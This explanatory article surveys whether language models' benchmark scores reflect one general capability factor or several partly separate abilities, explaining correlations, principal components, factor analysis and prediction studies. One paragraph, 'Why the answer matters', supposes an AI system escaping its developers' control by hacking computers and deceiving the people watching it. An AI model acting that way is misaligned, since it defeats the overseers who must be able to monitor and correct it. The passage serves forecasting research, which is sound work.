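# How uneven AI capabilities are: one general factor or many independent skills

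## What the dispute is about and the statistics it uses

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in how well they write code, solve mathematical problems, recall facts and read images. Researchers measure these differences by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, even when the tasks seem to have little in common. The research group Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, found that models rank in broadly the same order on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests. One natural interpretation is that a single general capability underlies most of the scores.

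Compared with people, however, the same models look very uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among language models' recent achievements a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students. Yet several leading models fail when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 visual puzzles that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it led most leaderboards for reasoning and coding at the time. Letting models write and run their own image-analysis code raised the scores to between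 24.7% and 50.6%, still far below the human average.

A model's capability profile is the set of levels it reaches on different skills at one time. Jaggedness is the unevenness of that profile, usually judged against what people find easy or hard. It shows up even within one narrow area. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on visual questions that ordinary people answer without trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6% overall, but it scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart and only 27.5% on counting. These scores treat a question as solved if any one of three attempts was right.

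Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrates "jagged intelligence" by noting that a Google model won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad while the best model on a clock-reading test read 50.1% of analog clocks correctly. People scored 90.1% on the clock test, according to the United Nations University.

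Human baselines of this kind depend heavily on how the test was built. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people with pen and paper, who answered 80.3% correctly. They then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with many that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and the human score on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. They had also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Su and colleagues similarly required three people to agree on the right answer and removed questions that models had already mastered. Such benchmarks are good for finding specific weaknesses in models but a poor guide to how common those weaknesses are, because the questions were selected to expose them.

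### Correlation and the positive manifold

The statistics in this dispute come from psychology. The oldest example is *General Intelligence*, a 1904 paper by the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who studied 33 boys at a preparatory school. He had their exam rankings in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, and he tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He also had a ranking of musical ability for the 22 who took music lessons. He then examined how closely a boy's standing on one measure was related to his standing on another.

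A correlation, written r, answers that question with a number between −1 and 1. For each test taker, let x be the distance from the average on one test and y the distance from the average on the other. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where Σ means "add up over all test takers". If those who are above average on one test are also above average on the other, the products xy are mostly positive and r comes out high. If the two tests have nothing to do with each other, positive and negative products cancel and r is near zero. Many studies of language models use rank correlations, which apply the same idea to each model's place in the order instead of its raw score.

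Spearman obtained these values:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek also tended to have a good ear, even though the two tests have little content in common. When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

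Language models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to correlate positively. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. All 66 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 across its own collection of benchmarks, which fell only to 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites means of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies, so the strength of the correlation varies with the models and tests chosen.

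The correlation between scores on two tests does not depend on how high the scores are on either test. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a mathematics test and 10, 15 and 20 on a clock-reading test. The correlation is 1, yet every model scores at least 50 points lower on clock-reading. The two observations behind this dispute are therefore compatible, because models can improve together on every skill and still be much better at some skills than others.

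### Components and the share of the variance

Six benchmarks give 15 pairwise correlations, which are easy to read in a table, but twelve give 66. Analysts therefore want to know whether a shorter description would do, and they usually use principal component analysis to find one. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between test takers as possible. The first component is the best single summary of this kind, and each later one captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.

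"Variation" here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Analysts usually first rescale every test to a variance of 1, so that a test with a wide range of scores does not dominate. K tests then have a total variance of K, and studies of language models most often report the first component's share of that total.

When every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r, simple algebra gives the share. No test stands out, so the best sum weights them all equally. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1 (otherwise one could inflate the variance just by using bigger weights), which makes each weight 1/√K. The tests' own variances then contribute 1 to the variance of the sum. Each test also overlaps with K − 1 others, which adds (K − 1)r. The first component therefore has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, and its share of the total is

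(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five tests all correlate with one another at Epoch AI's median of r = 0.73, the first principal component has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.73 = 3.92 out of a total of 5, or about 78%. The other four components split the remaining 22% equally.

The share also depends on the number of tests. At the same r = 0.73, two tests give a share of 87% and twelve give 75%, and the share falls towards 73% as more tests are added. Even five unrelated tests give 20%. A high percentage from a handful of benchmarks is therefore less impressive than the same percentage from forty.

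Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula holds up well with the mean in place of r. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports results for four benchmarks. In one group of models, the mean correlation is 0.90 and the first component accounts for 92% of the variance, compared with 92.5% from the formula. In another group, the mean is 0.73 and both the actual share and the formula's result are 80%. For Zhu's twelve benchmarks, the formula gives 81% and the actual share is 79.4%. The formula's result is slightly high because Zhu's mean is of rank correlations, while the component is calculated from the scores themselves. The fit is worse where some pairs of tests agree much more than others, since the component can give more weight to the tests that agree most. For a group of only four models with a mean correlation of 0.43, Krakauer reports 64% and the formula gives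 57%.

A large first component then means little more than that the benchmarks are highly correlated on average. Its size also depends on which benchmarks are included. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a broader collection of benchmarks with many missing scores, the first component captures only about half the variance.

### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis starts from a slightly different place. Where a component merely summarises the scores, a factor is part of a model of how they arise. In the simplest version each test taker has one unobserved level g, and the score on test i is

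score on test i = aᵢ · g + a remainder peculiar to that test

The number aᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly its scores move with the factor. With one factor and rescaled scores, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the part of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. Under the model, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, which can be checked. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

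A general factor is a single dimension that all the tests load on and that accounts for much of the variation between test takers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* provides a strong example.

The factor analysis in that 2026 paper covers 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounts for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on that factor, so each shares more than half of its variance with it (0.76² is about 0.58).

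Components and factors often give similar results, but they measure different things. A component summarizes all the variance, including the quirks and measurement errors of individual tests, while a factor covers only what the tests have in common, which is why Zhu prefers factors. Their percentages are therefore shares of different totals. The first component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance, and the first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the common variance.

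Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, compares the components in the real data with those in random data of the same shape and keeps only those that are clearly larger. In Zhu's data, the first component has a variance of 9.53, above the cut-off of 1.79 from random data. The second has a variance of 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so the method keeps only the first. Other rules can keep more, and part of the disagreement about how many abilities language models have comes from the choice of rule.

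### A statistical factor and a cause in the mind

Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He explicitly left the nature of this function open, and his wording allows for more than one. Later work repeatedly confirmed the correlations. Krakauer estimates that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people. The share is higher in Spearman's own small table, where the mean correlation is 0.61 and the formula gives 68%.

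Psychologists have never agreed on why scores on different mental tests correlate. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real mental capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all kinds of tests. The regularity does not prove that the capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, pointed out that scores could correlate without any general ability. If the mind consists of many independent processes and each test draws on a large sample of them, any two tests will share some processes, so their scores will correlate. Another explanation is that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood and so become correlated without a common source.

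For language models too, the statistic doesn't establish the cause, which could be one underlying ability or developers improving everything at once. The higher percentages for models also don't show that models are more "general" than people. Spearman compared schoolboys with each other, while studies of language models often pool systems released years apart, and Epoch AI warns that old and new models will rank in a similar order on almost any test.

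### Why the answer matters

Some of the catastrophes that people fear from AI would need several skills at once. To escape its developers' control and stay free, for instance, an AI system might have to break into computers, plan over weeks and deceive the people watching it. If so, each of these is a required skill, and each has a threshold, the level at which the skill counts as present. The catastrophe cannot happen until the best models have crossed every threshold. How long models have most of the skills but still lack one depends partly on the correlation between the skills. If the correlation is strong, the skills might arrive almost together and leave little warning, but if it is weak, that period could be long.

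Researchers fall roughly into three camps on how closely AI abilities are linked. Some hold that one general factor explains most of the differences between models, so a single number describes a model's capability fairly well. Others see a few partly separate abilities, such as reasoning and comprehension, that correlate but can advance at different rates. A third group expects unevenness to last, with models remaining far better than people at some tasks and worse at others even as all scores rise.

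## The view that one general factor explains most differences between models

On this view, a model's score depends mainly on its general capability and the test's difficulty, and much less on the test's subject. Successful prediction supports this view better than finding that a single component explains much of the variation in existing scores. If a few known results can predict a new model's score on a quite different test, the correlation between the tests holds beyond the data in which researchers first found it.

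### How 85% became 66%

A frequently cited estimate is that one general factor explains 85% of the variance in language models' test scores. It comes from *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, a preprint by Ilić (2023) that covers 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Most of the tests were subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in fields from virology to international law. Ilić dropped the many subjects on which models of that time did little better than guessing, which left 22 tests with a mean correlation of 0.84. One factor accounted for 85.4% of the variance, and a second raised the total only to 87%. A separate analysis of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of ten language tests, also gave 85%.

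Ilić then checked whether the factor depended on the choice of tests by drawing 20 tests at random, splitting them into two groups of ten and extracting a factor from each group. Across 100 repetitions, the models' scores on the two factors had an average correlation of 0.99. The factor was very stable, although most of the tests had the same format and came from the same collection of exams.

The journal version, *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a more complicated structure. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicate models, which left 591, included more mathematics, and regrouped the questions into 12 tests using a standard classification of human abilities. All the correlations between tests were still positive, but the mean fell to 0.73. Knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. The lowest correlation,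 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, so tests of the same subject were not always closely correlated.

The preprint mainly measured how much variance one factor accounted for. The biggest change was that Ilić and Gignac also tested whether a single factor could reproduce the pattern of correlations between the tests, and it did so poorly. The one-factor model scored 0.814 on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit for which they required at least 0.95. Their original hypothesis of four abilities beneath a general factor failed too, because the model produced negative variances, which are impossible.

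They settled on a bifactor model, in which a test can draw on a general factor g and also on a narrower factor k:

score on test i = aᵢ · g + bᵢ · k + a remainder peculiar to that test

All 12 tests load on a general factor, g, and only the tests of knowledge and of reading and writing also load on a narrower factor, k. Three pairs of very similar tests could share some of the variance that the factors didn't explain. This version fitted the data well, with a fit index of 0.977. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance and had a mean loading of 0.81, while k had a mean loading of 0.50 on its tests.

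By a rough calculation, about 12 points of the 20-point drop come from the lower correlations in the new data. When all tests load equally on a single factor, its share of the variance equals the correlation between any two of them, so a mean correlation of 0.84 corresponds to a share of about 84%, and one of 0.73 to about 73%. The other seven points or so come from the new structure, which assigns to k and to the similar pairs some of the variance that a single factor would otherwise explain.

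The general factor was still by far the largest source of differences between the models under this stricter analysis. Its correlation with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), was 0.54, compared with 0.11 for the narrower factor. Ilić and Gignac cautioned that none of their tests covered spatial ability and that such a narrow set may have inflated the general factor's share. They also raised the separate question of whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired achievement. The 75% from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* lies between the preprint's figure and the journal version's.

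### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

Developers have long known that models improve predictably with larger training runs. Scaling laws describe this pattern, usually as a curve that relates performance to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. These curves work well within one family of models, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2, but badly across families, because some developers get much more capability out of the same compute.

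In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto suggested in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that all model families share the same few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. If so, researchers can measure these capabilities from ordinary benchmark scores and use them in place of compute to predict performance.

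"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" began by extracting principal components from the scores of 77 models in 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school mathematics, programming and several languages. The models were base models, which had not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. All eight benchmarks had positive weights in the first component, ranging from 0.08 for truthfulness to 0.55 for school mathematics.

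The next step was to relate these components to compute. For a model m in family f, with compute C, they fitted a straight line:

component of m = θ_f · log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f is the family's efficiency. In each of the 12 families plotted, the line accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the first component. The slopes differed widely between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from the same company. This fits the idea of a common capability that developers reach with different amounts of compute.

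Finally, Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. They assumed that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here S₁ to S₃ are a model's first three components, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so performance on a task can stay near zero for a long time and then improve quickly while the underlying capability rises steadily.

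That shape matters because other researchers had described some abilities as "emergent", meaning that they seemed to appear suddenly and unpredictably in large models. Ruan and colleagues took four such tasks, estimated the curve from weaker models only and then predicted the accuracy of stronger ones. For comparison, they made the same predictions from training compute. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives the typical miss in percentage points:

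| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from components |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The components did better on every task. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues left the school mathematics benchmark out of the components because including it would have made the prediction too easy. They published their formulas in May 2024, before testing them on 20 models released over the following months, so they could not have adjusted the method to fit those models. The predictions held up for these models too, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the curves.

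The curves also predicted how well models would work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. For the strongest models, the typical error was about 1.5 percentage points on the AgentBench benchmark and about 6 on AgentBoard. This evidence is limited because the strongest models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 in one case and GPT-4 alone in the other. Still, both models had scored well above every model used to fit the curves. The programming benchmark had the largest weight in both predictions.

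The results support the idea that a few numbers capture most of the information about a model. Their support for a single number is less clear, because Ruan and colleagues used three components throughout and found that three usually worked best.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models are hard to put on a single scale because they have not all taken the same tests. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models approach a perfect score, and no old model could have solved anything in the hardest new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Its method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in.

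The index borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Every model m gets one capability C, and every benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score of m on b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

with the same S-shaped function as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. The first, ARC-AGI, consists of abstract visual puzzles and has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

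Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This is possible because different benchmarks have models in common. If a middling model has taken an easy benchmark that an old model also took, and a hard benchmark that a new model also took, it links the old and new models even though those two have no benchmark in common. The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models.

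The index supports a general factor only to the extent that one number per model reproduces the benchmark results. The formula allows only one capability per model, so it would produce a ranking from any set of scores. Ho and colleagues found that, on average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities, which makes the test fairly easy.

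The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores pooled from many benchmarks and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of METR's models, and checked it on the rest. The pooled scores accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks, so they predicted the time horizon better than most single benchmarks did.

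The formula's errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves recognising places in photographs. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. This pattern suggests a second dimension in the data. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully capture a model's abilities and that they used one for simplicity.

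### Do related subjects correlate much more?

If abilities in different subjects were largely separate, two mathematics tests should agree much more closely than a mathematics test and a coding test. Epoch AI examined this with 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (Epoch AI's data page swaps these two values in one passage and gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms the figures given here.)

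Epoch AI concludes that a common factor drives AI capabilities. Benchmarks in the same category correlate only slightly more strongly than benchmarks in different categories, which fits that reading. The gap is larger when the correlations are squared to give the share of variation in rankings that two benchmarks have in common, which is about 62% within a category and 46% across categories. The individual correlations are also imprecise, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Some are probably too high because the benchmarks cover models released years apart.

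Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the benchmarks. This adds little evidence for a general factor, because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. The lowest correlation, 0.46, is more informative, because it means the general ranking is a poor guide to performance on at least one benchmark.

### Filling in missing scores with BenchPress

The largest prediction test so far is in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), by Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including recent tests of coding, web search and long documents. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs had a score. They built a program called BenchPress to estimate the rest.

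BenchPress relies on the table having a low rank. Suppose first that one general factor explained everything. After rescaling each benchmark, the score of model m on benchmark b would be the model's level times the benchmark's loading:

score = g_m · a_b

Every row of the table would then be a multiple of the same pattern, and mathematicians say that such a table has rank 1. In a table of rank 2, each row is a mixture of two patterns:

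score = g_m · a_b + h_m · c_b

Two numbers describe each model and two describe each benchmark, so 434 numbers would be enough to reproduce all 11,172 cells in the table. Real scores never follow such a formula exactly, so the claim is that two patterns capture the table's regularities and that the rest is mostly noise.

To find the best rank, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores, predicted them with formulas of different ranks and compared the predictions with the actual scores. Rank 2 gave the smallest errors. They also analyzed parts of the table with no gaps. For 42 models on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90.4% of the variance and the first two for 97.6%. For 11 models on seven benchmarks, the figures were 78.2% and 91.2%. These tables are very small, and in such tables a few components will always account for much of the variance.

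All 133 benchmarks load on the first of the two patterns in the same direction and with broadly similar strength, and it ranks models roughly by their average performance. This is the general factor again, found in a much more varied set of tests than Ilić used. The second pattern separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search, and is largely unrelated to models' overall performance.

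The main test hid half of each model's known scores, and BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Guessing the average for each benchmark gave a median error of about 10 points, and also accounting for only the model's overall strength reduced it to about 8. One number per model helped, but most of the improvement came from BenchPress's finer adjustments. The final program is slightly more flexible than the rank-2 formula because it gives each model an overall level and then adds a rank-2 correction.

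Another test is more favorable to the general-factor view. For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had BenchPress predict scores after they removed every other benchmark in the same category, so that it estimated a mathematics score, for example, without any other mathematics scores. This did not detectably increase the errors, but removing the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, whatever their subject, did.

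Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress by predicting the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures are too favourable because they counted the known scores as predictions with no error. GPT-5.1 had 37 scores, so with ten known, more than a quarter of the scores counted as predictions were correct by definition. The main test's error of 4.6 points does not have this problem. It fell to 4.4 points in an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

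The public scores have weaknesses of their own. Most come from the companies that made the models, and testing conditions vary. Some of the correlations also rest on very few models. Scores on GDPval, which consists of professional work tasks, correlate at 0.99 with scores on WideSearch, a test of searching the web, but only five models had taken both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading any real connection into this. (Their review of earlier work also credits Ilić and Gignac's article with the 85% that comes from the preprint.)

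### Unequal preparation

A defender of the general factor can also argue that some of the remaining differences in how benchmarks rank models arise because developers train their models on some kinds of task more than others. A model that has practised a type of question will do better on it than an equally capable model that has not.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), researchers gave every model the same short training on a benchmark before scoring the models, using a single example and then the test questions. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems, agreed much more closely after this training than before it.

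If this were true in general, the correlations in public data would understate how much the models have in common. But GSM8K and MathQA are similar tests. A general factor would be supported only if the same thing happened with tests as different as coding and recognising places in photographs.

### What the view implies for new skills

People who accept this view expect new skills to arrive roughly together and in a predictable order. The order follows from the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each model has one level of capability, every company's models gain easier skills before harder ones, and a model that can do a harder task should nearly always be able to do an easier one.

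The time between two arrivals depends on how far apart the difficulties are and how fast the best models improve. Let v be that speed in index points per year, and let a skill count as present when models score 50%. Then

time between arrivals = (D₂ − D₁) / v

Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, models would acquire two skills that differ in difficulty by seven points six months apart. Faster progress shortens all the gaps in proportion but leaves the order unchanged. Whether models acquire skills at roughly the same time therefore depends on the skills' difficulty and the speed of progress, as well as on how correlated the skills are. Even if one factor explained all the differences between models, a skill 40 points harder than the others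 would come almost three years later at the current rate.

Whether models gain two skills at the same time also depends on the success rate required. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, so models should reach 50% on both at the same time. But WeirdML has a gentler slope, so reaching 80% on it takes about 11 more index points than reaching 80% on ARC-AGI, a delay of roughly nine months at the current rate. If a dangerous task requires reliable performance, skills that first appear together could still become usable at different times.

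Difficulty in this sense means difficulty for AI systems. Epoch AI points out that its method compares models with one another and does not measure how hard a task is for people. The predicted order of skills can therefore look strange and still be consistent across models. For example, models may master expert-level mathematics before they can read a clock. A forecaster has to estimate a skill's difficulty from test results, not from intuition about what is easy.

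Forecasting is hardest for skills that no model has yet. When every model scores near zero, the S-shaped curve is flat and the data cannot show whether the steep part is near or far. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make the forecast dates for those skills too late. Ruan and colleagues could predict sudden improvements from models that did only slightly better than chance, but they still needed models that had begun to succeed.

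## The view that there are a few partly separate abilities

Some of the best evidence for a general factor also points to more than one dimension. Ruan and colleagues' predictions usually worked best with three components, and BenchPress's with two patterns. Supporters of the middle view agree that a few dimensions capture most of the differences between models, but they think the smaller dimensions are real abilities.

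### Three abilities in early language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and had from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters.

Three factors together explained 82% of the variance. Judging by the loadings, comprehension accounted for 33%, reasoning for 31% and core language modelling for 17%. Comprehension tasks included summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage, and reasoning tasks included mathematical word problems and abstract patterns. Core language modelling means predicting the next word of ordinary text, which developers train a model to do first.

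Burnell and colleagues then correlated each factor with the logarithm of model size and with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions:

| | Comprehension | Reasoning | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | 0.44 | −0.50 |

Larger models were better at all three abilities. Size seemed to matter most for comprehension, but this is uncertain because there were so few models that the margins of error overlap widely. Instruction-tuned models reasoned better but predicted ordinary text worse, and the margins of error for these two correlations do not overlap. If a single factor explained everything and all tests loaded positively on it, tuning could not be linked to higher scores on one group of tests and lower scores on another.

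The three abilities also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. A general factor above all three could produce these correlations, but only if its loadings were about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. This is because the correlation between two abilities should equal the product of their loadings. Such a factor would be almost identical to comprehension, and it would explain only about a quarter of the variation in reasoning.

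These results come from only 29 language models. The three-factor model scored 0.61 on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit, far below the 0.95 that Ilić and Gignac required for their own model. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, sorted the tasks into nearly the same groups. But two OpenAI models, the largest versions of InstructGPT, scored more than three standard deviations above the mean on reasoning, and no other model was much more than one above it. Those two account for more than three-quarters of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor mostly reflects the gap between them and the other 27.

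### Eight factors, and how the method shapes them

A later analysis found eight factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, with three different wordings of the instructions for each task. A journal published the work in 2026 under the title *From Benchmarks to Skills*. The eight factors, which they named with the help of language models, were:

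- general language understanding
- fine-grained inference between sentences, and bias
- reading and summarising long documents
- truthful instruction-following
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
- precision in summaries and calculations
- graduate-level reasoning

The groups combine tests that are usually put in different categories. For example, a test of whether summaries are faithful and a test of mathematics both load on precision, perhaps because a small mistake ruins the answer in either.

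The eight factors differ greatly in size. Squaring the loadings that Maimon and colleagues list for a factor's strongest tasks, adding the squares and dividing by 44 gives a minimum for that factor's share of the total variance. This minimum is about 14% for general language understanding, 13% for long documents, 7% for fine-grained inference, 5% for specialist knowledge, 3% each for precision and graduate-level reasoning, and 1% for social and ethical judgement. The highest loading for social and ethical judgement on any task is 0.38, which corresponds to 14% of that task's variance.

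The number eight depends on the rules for choosing it. Maimon and colleagues kept components with a variance above 1 and aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. A cut-off of 1 is lenient, because with 60 models and 44 tasks, even random scores would produce a largest component with a variance of around 3. But when they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. When they used only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared.

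None of the eight is a general factor, but the method makes one unlikely to appear. Factor analysis finds how much a set of factors explains together, and leaves open how to divide the credit among them. Suppose test A loads 0.8 on reasoning and 0.4 on comprehension, while test B loads 0.4 on reasoning and 0.8 on comprehension. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the tests should correlate at

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64

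A general factor on which both tests load 0.85, plus a contrast on which A loads +0.28 and B loads −0.28, gives the same correlation:

0.85 × 0.85 − 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.64

Switching between such descriptions is called rotation. Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and tries to give each one a small group of tasks with high loadings, which splits up any general factor. One large factor plus several small ones could therefore fit the data equally well. But rotation cannot reduce the number of dimensions, so in the example a single factor would be enough only if the contrast were zero.

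Maimon and colleagues also compared the average of the eight skill scores with 13 models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.73, but a simple average of the task scores did better, at about 0.86. Separate skills evidently add little to predictions of overall popularity. They are more useful for explaining how two models with nearly identical ratings differ, as in one pair that Maimon and colleagues describe.

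Maimon and colleagues also estimated the factors from 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The errors were three to four times as large as for the older models. They interpret this as movement within the same set of skills, but we would also expect larger errors if the newer models differed in ways the old factors missed.

### A dimension that separates Claude from other models

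Epoch AI provides the clearest case of a small dimension in more recent models, even though its index gives each model a single number. Its 2025 component analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning-effort settings, it used the best result.

Many scores were still missing, and principal component analysis needs a complete table. Epoch AI first stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where small differences in score can reflect large differences in ability. It then estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases in the data, giving closer matches more weight.

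The largest component, which captures about half the variance, looks like general capability. The twelve benchmarks that matter most to it all have positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only one other component stood out at all from those in random data, and it was borderline. These are its largest weights:

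| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very advanced mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
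| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, compared with other models, it is better at agentic tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is unrelated to overall capability. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

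The statistical evidence for this component is weak, and the estimated scores may make the component look stronger than it is. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, using them to fill in its missing scores will make the family look more alike than it is. Successive versions of Claude are also far from independent examples. Still, Ho and colleagues' prediction errors for Claude models and the second pattern in BenchPress also set coding apart from other skills. These studies use some of the same public scores, so their agreement is only partly independent.

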